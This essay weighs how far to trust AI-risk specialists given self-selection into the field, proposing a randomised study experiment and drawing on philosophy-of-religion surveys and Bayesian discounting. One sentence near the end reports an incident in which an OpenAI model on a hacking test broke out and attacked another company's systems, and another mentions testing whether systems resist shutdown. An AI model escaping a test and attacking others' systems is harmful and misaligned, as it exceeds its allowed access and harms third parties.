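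Students who meet the arguments in a course on another subject are closer to people assigned to examine them. In *How my students think about AI*, dvd describes teaching global politics at an American public university in 2026. AI took an end-of-semester slot that might otherwise have gone to Ukraine, Iran or tariffs, and students read about AI risk before discussing it. They were generally unconvinced that an AI told to make paperclips would destroy the world, because they thought a system capable of that would understand what the person had meant. But they were extremely gloomy about jobs, and many raised their hands to agree that AI's economic effects would cause them personally to starve.

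Another instructor at a state school replied that some students had found the arguments for existential risk convincing but many were sceptical. Neither instructor counted students' opinions before and after the classes, and taking a few classes is far from studying the arguments closely. Still, these reports fit Philip Trammell's prediction that most people would remain unpersuaded.

### A lottery for study time

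No study described so far combines a randomised control group, weeks of work on AI risk, and experts who didn't volunteer to study it. A study with all three might run as follows.

1. The organisers draw names at random from a list of experts, such as recent authors in machine learning, economics and engineering. They invite these people to a paid study about technology without naming AI risk. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* describes a similar precaution in a 2022 survey.
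2. Everyone who agrees answers questions on several subjects, including the chance of an AI catastrophe and how much they have already read about it. The organisers fix the meaning of "serious" at this point, perhaps as a chance of at least 10%.
3. A lottery picks half of the participants, and the organisers offer them four weeks of paid part-time study with the best material from both sides. Field notes that machine-learning researchers in Gates's interviews preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing, so a reading list of forum essays would be a poor test.
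4. Everyone answers the same questions at the end, and again six months and a year later. This includes people who turned down the offer and people who gave up halfway.

The lottery makes the two halves equal, on average, in prior worry, taste for strange arguments and number of friends in AI safety, without the organisers having to measure any of these. Field also assigned readings at random, but they took only a few minutes.

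Here is an invented result for 400 experts.

| | Offered paid study | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Studied the arguments | 120 (60%) | 10 (5%) |
| Call the risk serious afterwards | 76 (38%) | 54 (27%) |

The offer made people 11 percentage points more likely to call the risk serious. That understates the effect of studying, because many people turned the offer down and a few in the other group studied on their own. Out of every 100 people, the offer led 55 to study who otherwise wouldn't have. If only studying changes opinions, the 11 extra worried people must come from those 55. Written out, with Y for calling the risk serious and D for having studied, the effect on people whom the offer led to study is

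[P(Y | offered) − P(Y | not offered)] / [P(D | offered) − P(D | not offered)] = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points.

Comparing the people who studied with those who didn't would be a mistake, because the two groups may already have differed. Suppose that in the group offered a place, 60 of the 120 who studied call the risk serious (50%), as do 16 of the 80 who declined (20%). If 30% of those who studied would have called it serious anyway, then ten points of the 30-point gap reflect a difference that existed before anyone studied.

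The 11-point figure needs fewer assumptions than the 20-point one, which requires that the offer affect opinions only by getting people to study. If being offered thousands of dollars makes the subject seem important even to people who decline, dividing by 0.55 exaggerates the effect of studying. The same happens if the organisers count somebody who quit after two weeks as not having studied, even though those two weeks changed their mind. The calculation also requires that the offer not deter anyone who would otherwise have studied, and that participants not pass on what they learn. If someone in the study group persuades an officemate in the control group, the effect will look too small.

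The 20 points also apply only to people who studied because of the offer, not to the 40% who would refuse even when paid or the 5% who would study without an offer. People who now work on AI risk presumably resemble that 5%, so the study could show that the arguments persuade ordinary experts without showing how much of the agreement within the field comes from the arguments. In the example, 62% of those offered a place still don't call the risk serious, so Trammell could be right about the majority even if study has a large effect.

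With 400 people the estimates would be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 20 points for the effect of the offer, and from about 3 to 37 points for the effect of studying. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference, the organisers would need about 280 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for people's answers at the start of the study.

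### People who drop out

Those figures assume that everyone answers the final questionnaire. Suppose only 160 of the 200 people offered study answer it, and 61 of them call the risk serious. The share among those who answered is still 38%. But the share of all 200 would be 30.5% (61/200) if none of the missing 40 think the risk is serious, and 50.5% (101/200) if all of them do.

If the share in a control group with no missing answers is 27%, the effect of the offer could be anywhere from 3.5 to 23.5 percentage points, before allowing for chance. The effect of studying could be anywhere from 6 to 43 points. If ten people were missing instead of 40, the range for the full group's share would be five points wide instead of 20.

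Real courses lose many participants. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project, even though they had applied to take part. Experts reading about a subject they hadn't chosen might give up sooner, although payment would keep some going. Sceptics might leave because the readings annoyed them, or the most worried might leave because the readings upset them. The organisers couldn't assume that these departures balanced out.

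But people who abandon the course can still answer the questionnaire. Gates got replies from 82 of 86 researchers months after a single conversation. The organisers should therefore pay participants for completing the final questionnaire separately from their study time, and keep asking those who have stopped reading to complete it.

### Persuasion and truth

Suppose the experiment runs without problems and studying the material raises the share of participants who call the risk serious by 20 points. That result would measure how persuasive the material is to people like them. The material might have persuaded them because it is right, because it is well written, or because nobody has yet worked out the best reply. Random assignment removes selection among the readers but not among the arguments.

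What an outsider needs is again a likelihood ratio, this time

P(20-point effect | the risk is serious) / P(20-point effect | it is not).

The experiment can't supply either probability, because it studies only one claim, and nobody knows whether that claim is true. The organisers could estimate both probabilities roughly by having other groups study claims already known to be true or false. In the 1960s, for example, some chemists believed in polywater, a supposed new form of water, and a 1969 letter to *Nature* warned that it might convert the rest of the world's water if it escaped. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. If experts who studied the 1969 evidence became as worried about polywater as others did about AI, the AI result would be much weaker evidence that the risk is serious.

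The organisers would need more than one false claim, since some are more convincing than others. They would also need true warnings that once looked doubtful, such as the 1970s warning that chemicals in spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying the warnings had an effect of at least 20 points for six in ten true ones and two in ten false ones. An effect that large for AI would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, and would raise an outsider's probability that the AI warning is true from 10% to 25%. The hard part would be finding past disputes that resemble AI risk and that experts wouldn't recognise or look up.

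Trials on conspiracy theories and misconceptions show that good information can move people towards the truth. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message with no conversation kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, which suggests that rapport with the AI didn't produce most of it. But the researchers chose to argue against beliefs they considered false. To learn whether true claims are more persuasive, they would also have to argue for false ones with equal skill and see whether those arguments were less effective.

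Letting advocates for each side select its readings and answer the other side's would help with the choice of material. The organisers could randomise which side came last. If Nuño Sempere is right that few people have worked at length on the sceptical case, the organisers should pay capable sceptics to develop it for some months before the study begins. Even with equal time and money, one side might still have more talented advocates. Editing both sets of readings into the same plain style would reduce the influence of fear that the Oxford dissertation found.

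The organisers could also test whether study improves judgement by asking both groups for forecasts that events will settle within a year or two, such as whether AI systems will reach a given score or whether developers will report a certain kind of accident. A standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36, so lower is better. If study makes people both more worried and more accurate than the control group, their worry deserves more trust than if their accuracy stays the same. But it might not deserve much more, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on near-term questions had almost no relation to estimates of long-term risk.

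### Cost, and who would still be new to it

The basic version of this study is affordable. If 560 experts take part, each receiving $100 for each of the four questionnaires, and 168 of them accept an offer of 40 hours' study at $100 an hour, the payments come to $896,000. Staff and advocates would cost extra, and each group studying another claim would add several hundred thousand dollars. The 2022 alignment course cost £440 per student, but students weren't paid for their time.

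Finding the experts would be harder. AI Impacts' 2023 survey took 16 minutes and had a 15% response rate. If 3% agreed to a study that might take a week's worth of working hours, the organisers would need to contact nearly 19,000 people, slightly more than the survey did. The lottery would still make the two groups comparable, but both would be made up of experts with time to spare. Senior researchers at AI companies, whose opinions outsiders might most like to know, would have the least reason to take part for $100 an hour.

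Cheaper versions would answer narrower questions. When more qualified students apply for an AI safety course than it can take, the staff could assign some of the places at random and survey everyone who applied. That would show how studying AI risk affects the views of people who want to study it. An instructor who teaches several politics classes could randomly assign some of them to study AI risk and the rest to study another topic. This would reach people who hadn't sought out the subject, though not experts. The Forecasting Research Institute could also randomly select members of its existing panel to study AI risk, and the only added costs would be for the study time and any extra questions.

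It may also be too late to find experts who are completely new to the subject. Even in early 2022, 76% of the researchers in Gates's interviews had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. But many people still know little beyond the headlines, including many of the AI experts in Field's survey. None of the students in dvd's 2026 summer course had heard of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out and attacked another company's systems.

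The organisers could therefore still recruit experts who haven't studied the arguments, provided they record what each one has already heard. But by 2026, many of the most easily persuaded experts have presumably read further and become worried, and those who remain include many who heard a short version and found it silly. A lottery held now might show a smaller effect than the same lottery would have ten years ago, even with better arguments.

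## How far to trust experts who chose their subject

Nobody has chosen by lottery who studies AI risk, so outsiders still have to decide how much to trust experts who chose the subject themselves. Philosophers have argued for years about the same problem in their own field. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't, and there is some evidence about what the specialists believed before they entered the field.

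### Philosophers of religion

In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey of 931 philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers (De Cruz, 2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*). When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with a broader group, the figures were 78% and 17%, leaving out people who gave some other answer.

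People can get either answer about God from experts, depending on which experts they choose. Atheists cite philosophers as a whole. The online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* replies that the relevant experts are philosophers of religion, and that selection shapes the wider profession too. People make the same choice about AI when they cite either safety researchers or machine-learning researchers in general.

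The 2009 figures also give a rough idea of how strong selection into a real field can be. Pearce's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* counts 136 theists. About 34 of them (25%) specialised in religion, compared with about 13 of the other 795 philosophers (1.6%). If studying religion changed nobody's mind, theists were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to take it up. With selection that strong, if 10% of a population thought AI risk was serious, 63% of the field drawn from it would think so. For 90% of the field to think so, about 37% of the population would already have to. The factor of 15 is imprecise because it rests on only 47 specialists, and selection into AI safety may be stronger or weaker.

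Specialists differ from their colleagues on other questions too, but by less. In 2020 the gap on God was 61 percentage points, and the widest gap in any other speciality was about 30. In Newcomb's problem, you choose whether to take one box or two after someone has filled them according to a prediction of your choice. 23% of decision theorists would take only one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Few people have a firm opinion about the problem before they study it, so study, or time spent with other specialists, probably explains more of this gap than of the gap on God.

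### Who changed sides

De Cruz's own survey covered 139 philosophers of religion, whom she recruited through a mailing list and blogs. When she asked why they had chosen the subject, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity. She also asked how their beliefs had changed, and her figures allow a rough estimate of what they originally believed. This table leaves out those whose present beliefs don't fit any of its categories.

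| | Now theists | Now atheists or agnostics | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started as religious believers | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Started as atheists or agnostics | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Theists made up 73% of this group at the start and 72% at the time of the survey. People changed their minds in both directions, but the changes almost cancelled out, so the majority was theist mainly because most people were already theists when they entered the field. Nobody can do this calculation for AI risk. AI Impacts asked researchers how much thought they had given the subject, but not what they had believed beforehand.

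Even with these data, people disagree about how studying the subject affects belief. Adriano Mannino, whose analysis Pearce quotes, used earlier figures from De Cruz in which 11.8% of specialists had moved towards atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% towards theism. He concluded that selection explains the theist majority and that expertise, if anything, counts against theism. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, pointed out that there were far more theists to begin with. He calculated that 20% of theists had changed sides, compared with 39% of non-theists, so non-theists were nearly twice as likely to move towards theism as theists were to move away from it.

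Rasmussen divided by the number of people who hold each view now, when he should have used the number who held it at the start. The table gives 14% for believers and 34% for non-believers, so his point still holds after the correction. But it may not hold once we count people who left the field. A believer who loses faith may also lose interest in the philosophy of religion, and an atheist who finds the arguments for God weak has little reason to spend a career on them. Suppose that 15 such believers and 30 such atheists had left. Counting them would change the rates to 27% for believers and 18% for non-believers, and Mannino would be right. Researchers can correct for entry selection if they know where people started, but to correct for exit selection they also have to find those who left.

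### Bias inside the field

There are other worries about these specialists besides selection. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, argue that the field is too partisan, too polemical, too narrow and too ready to judge arguments by religious standards. They blame unconscious bias and group loyalty. They note that a philosopher at a religious college who stops believing in God may lose his job and endanger his marriage, while a metaphysician who abandons a theory about how objects persist through time keeps her job.

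They also describe experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which participants read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People who already held strong views became more extreme, and the effect was strongest among those who knew the most. This casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from close study, that study tends to improve judgement. If people react to arguments about AI risk in the same way, years of reading would make the worried more worried and the sceptics more sceptical, however serious the risk really was. But that didn't happen in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, where both groups' median estimates moved slightly towards each other.

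Draper and Nichols rely mostly on experiments with people who aren't philosophers, and they assume that their readers will recognise the field's faults without proof. De Cruz is less pessimistic. Only 18% of her specialists reported little or no change in their religious views, which she takes as a sign that prejudice is less serious than critics suppose. But philosophers may exaggerate how open-minded they have been, and many of the changes were to better arguments for the same belief.

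### Where the comparison fails

Prior belief is less likely to explain why AI specialists are worried than why philosophers of religion are theists, at least for the early AI specialists. Many people acquire a religion in childhood, long before they can judge the arguments for it, but hardly anyone grows up believing that AI will destroy humanity. Some of the first people to warn about that danger had set out to build AI themselves.

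The evidence about AI also changes much faster. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds because of what new systems could do, and philosophers of religion seldom get new evidence of that kind. Specialists in AI risk may therefore know relevant facts that other people haven't learned yet.

The non-specialists differ as well. Most philosophers have met the standard arguments about God during their training, so those who reject the arguments have usually heard them. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Severin Field's survey hardly knew what instrumental convergence was, so their lack of worry is weaker evidence against AI risk than other philosophers' atheism is against God's existence.

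Hiring seems to select for believers more strongly in AI safety than in the philosophy of religion. A secular philosophy department can employ an atheist to teach the philosophy of religion, but AI safety organisations have little reason to hire people who doubt the risk. The factor of 15 could therefore be too low for AI safety's professional staff, even if it is too high for the field's founders.

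### How a novice can choose

Alvin Goldman showed that a follower's agreement adds nothing to a guru's opinion while studying the broader question of how a novice who can't judge a subject directly might choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

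Novices can't check most of what experts say, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. It is weak evidence in the case of AI risk because, as Nuño Sempere argues, far more people have worked full time on one side's answers. Goldman also warns that a quick and smooth reply can come from practice in debating.

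Credentials don't settle much either. A prize in computing certifies skill with neural networks, and there is no equivalent credential for forecasting extinction. Track records would be better evidence, but those from the forecasting tournament couldn't show who was right about long-range risk.

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. When only one of two experts has such an interest, the novice should prefer the other. AI experts with no interest at all are hard to find, since developers and safety organisations both have something to gain. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline is even harder to allow for, because the colleagues a novice would ask for a second opinion share it.

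The remaining consideration is how many experts agree. Goldman argues that additional experts add weight only if they are at least partly independent of one another, so a small group can outweigh a large one. He wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle about independence is true in general and thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

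The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes a test that is easier to apply, which is whether one should have expected the experts to agree before hearing from them. If their agreement was certain in advance, he argues, the opinions of twenty experts are worth no more than one. A similar point holds for a single expert. Write S for the hypothesis that the risk is serious and W for the discovery that a particular person is worried. Since P(W | S) can't be more than 1,

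P(S | W) = P(W | S) × P(S) / P(W) ≤ P(S) / P(W).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious, and is 95% sure that a new employee of an AI safety organisation will be worried about it. Learning that the employee is worried can raise the outsider's estimate of the risk from 10% to 10.5% at most. If the outsider had thought a certain economist only 30% likely to be worried, learning that she is could raise the estimate to as much as 33%. Learning that the employee is not worried could change the estimate much more than learning that the employee is.

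The same test applies to sceptics. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration unsurprisingly had doubts at the start. The fact that they still had doubts at the end is better evidence, because it was less predictable.

### What the cause of a belief can show

People who already believe in the risk may learn that they came to believe in it partly because of a friend, a workshop or a wish to do important work, and wonder whether they should now be less confident.

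In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief, but it is also a good reason for it, so learning the cause of a belief doesn't always undermine it. The problem arises when the cause isn't a reason, as when someone believes something because they want their career to have cosmic significance.

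White also uses the example of a party whose host lets in only people who hold a certain belief. The host's rule explains why everyone in the room agrees, but not why any particular guest holds the belief. A guest who learns about the rule should stop being impressed by the agreement, but she has learned nothing new about her own reasons, which may be excellent. Similarly, entry and exit selection can explain why a field is full of worried people without explaining why any one of them is worried.

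*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) is about influences on a person's own beliefs. Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her rule, as De Cruz quotes it, is that people should revise a belief if learning of such an influence gives them "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken. De Cruz's example is a voter who comes to fear immigration after a political campaign sends her fake news chosen to suit her anxieties. When she finds out, she should doubt the belief, because fake news is an unreliable guide to immigration.

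Someone who became worried about AI at a workshop, and later learned that its organisers had set out to frighten people, would have reason to doubt that worry. Coming across the subject through a friend would not be a reason for doubt unless people with such friends tend to get the question wrong. De Cruz likewise argues that if a Christian philosopher's upbringing led him to the philosophy of religion, that is no reason for doubt unless Christians are worse at philosophy, although he should be careful not to mistake his colleagues' agreement for everybody's.

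Vavova's rule is fair to individuals but hard to apply to AI risk. To know whether people with a certain background tend to get the question wrong, we would need to know the right answer, or at least have a good record of their answers to similar questions. Under this rule, most worried researchers and most sceptics can therefore keep their beliefs.

### The objections nobody made

Many people who could have become philosophers didn't, because they died young, lacked the opportunity or did something else. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Nathan Ballantyne argues that some of them would have thought of strong objections that no actual philosopher has considered, and that thinking about this should make philosophers less sure of their views.

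Ballantyne's argument is stronger for AI risk than for a subject that people enter regardless of their opinions. The missing objections in most of philosophy might have helped any side, but in AI risk most of them would probably be sceptical, because people who doubt the risk are less likely to study it.

The selection-bias objection has limits, because every field has people who never joined it. Evolutionary biology would have more critics if more creationists had become biologists, but few people think this casts doubt on the theory. Biologists have tested it in so many ways that a strong objection would probably have turned up anyway. Researchers can also test some of the steps in the case for AI catastrophe, such as whether systems resist shutdown. Missing critics matter less for those steps than for the ones nobody can test yet.

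De Cruz reaches a similar view of her own field. She doesn't think self-selection alone should make a philosopher of religion less confident, but she thinks it matters that the field has hardly examined any views except Christian belief, a generic theism and scientific naturalism. She compares this to choosing carefully among three printed answers to a puzzle, then finding that someone tore out the pages with the other 27.

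How much confidence to give up depends on what the missing people might have found. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% on the arguments available. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the missing people would have produced an objection that lowered this to 5%, and a 10% chance that they would have produced an argument that raised it to 80%. Her estimate should then be

0.6 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 39.5%.

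These numbers are invented, and no one can be confident about arguments they haven't seen. But the calculation shows that allowing for a strong missing objection needn't reduce a high estimate to a low one.

### Outsiders and people who can judge

This researcher can do something about the problem, while an outsider who relies on testimony mostly can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* helps explain why. In its example, a sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and when it is on, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and the time of day no longer matters.

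An outsider uses an expert's belief as evidence that the argument is good, and selection bias makes that evidence weaker. A person who could judge the argument perfectly wouldn't need this evidence, so it wouldn't matter to them how the experts entered the field. Nobody can judge this argument perfectly, so expert opinion remains useful even to people who have studied it for years, though less so as their own judgement improves.

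For people who can judge the arguments, selection bias is mainly a reason to look for missing ones. Draper and Nichols recommend that philosophers of religion try hard to construct good arguments against their own beliefs. They imagine a philosopher who spends all his time building arguments for God and finding flaws in arguments against. He may sincerely report that all the good arguments are on one side, but he should have little confidence in that result because of how he searched. A safety researcher could avoid his mistake by spending a month on the best case for a 1% risk and by asking former colleagues why they left. A sceptic could spend a month on the best case for a 50% risk.

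### The doubts of people who never looked

None of this shows that the worried specialists are wrong. Draper and Nichols say that bias in their field does not show whether any position in it is true or false. An outsider who decides to ignore the specialists' agreement should return to their estimate of the risk from before they heard of it, which might be 1% or 20%. Ignoring the agreement gives them no new reason to think that the risk is low.

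That earlier opinion has causes too. Someone who has never read the arguments and finds an AI catastrophe absurd because it sounds like a film would probably find it absurd even if the risk were serious. By Goldman's standard and Barnett's, an outsider can learn almost nothing from this person's doubt. Public disbelief is therefore no better as a neutral starting point than specialists' worry.

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how people dismiss others by attributing biases to them. One difficulty is that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Sceptics of AI risk can see that safety researchers chose their subject but may not notice that they themselves chose not to study it.

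The two discounts needn't be equal. A specialist who read the arguments had some chance of finding a fatal mistake, even if prior belief made that chance small, while a person who never read them had none. Doubters who read them, such as David Thorstad and Ben Garfinkel, could have been persuaded, so an outsider shouldn't treat their doubts like those of people who dismissed the idea on hearing it.

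### Deferring at a discount

Many people respond by discounting worried experts' views somewhat. The 80,000 Hours staff member who deferred to such experts "at a discount", in a comment under Sempere's post, first settled on a fairly high probability, though lower than the experts' own, based on the experts' arguments. They then lowered their estimates because of worries like Sempere's and ended up near 5%. They thought his post had little relevance for people like them, whose estimates already allowed for the problem.

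The commenter was right not to lower the 5% again after reading the post, but may already have counted the same doubt twice. If the commenter's first estimate was lower than the experts' partly because the commenter distrusted them, then lowering it further for selection bias counted that distrust again.

A person can avoid this by keeping each piece of evidence separate and applying each doubt only to the evidence it concerns. In this invented example, someone starts with an estimate of 2%, reads the arguments, and then learns that most specialists find the risk serious.

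| Stage | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | – | 2% |
| After judging the arguments | 5 | 9% |
| After learning that specialists agree, if selection played no part | 4 | 29% |
| After learning that specialists agree, allowing for selection | 1.5 | 13% |

Allowing for selection among the specialists reduces the multiplier for their agreement from 4 to 1.5, which gives an estimate of 13%. A person who then cuts this to 5%, just to be safe, has gone too far. Even a multiplier of 1 would leave the estimate at 9%, where it was before they heard from the specialists. Going lower treats agreement that the risk is serious as evidence that it isn't, which could make sense only if the person had expected even more agreement.

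Doubts about missing arguments should reduce the multiplier of 5, which applies before the specialists' agreement is counted. If the multiplier falls to 3, the estimate after reading is about 6%, and the specialists' agreement then raises it to about 8%. The same people may be responsible for both reductions, because a sceptic who leaves the field makes the remaining specialists look more united and also takes away unwritten objections. It is legitimate to count both effects, provided that the first reduces only the weight given to the specialists' agreement and the second only the weight given to the arguments.

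People can also count the case for worry twice. If the specialists are worried because of arguments that a reader has already judged, their agreement is partly the same evidence, and even 1.5 may be too high. Their agreement should count for more if they know things the reader couldn't assess, such as how unreleased systems behave in tests.

Nobody can look up the right multipliers, and two sensible people might choose very different ones. The 80,000 Hours commenter's 5% may be a reasonable estimate, but the comment gives only the final figure, so a reader can't tell how large each reduction was or whether the same worry caused both. Anyone who gives experts' views reduced weight could make their estimate easier to check by recording it before reading the arguments, after judging them, and after taking the experts into account.
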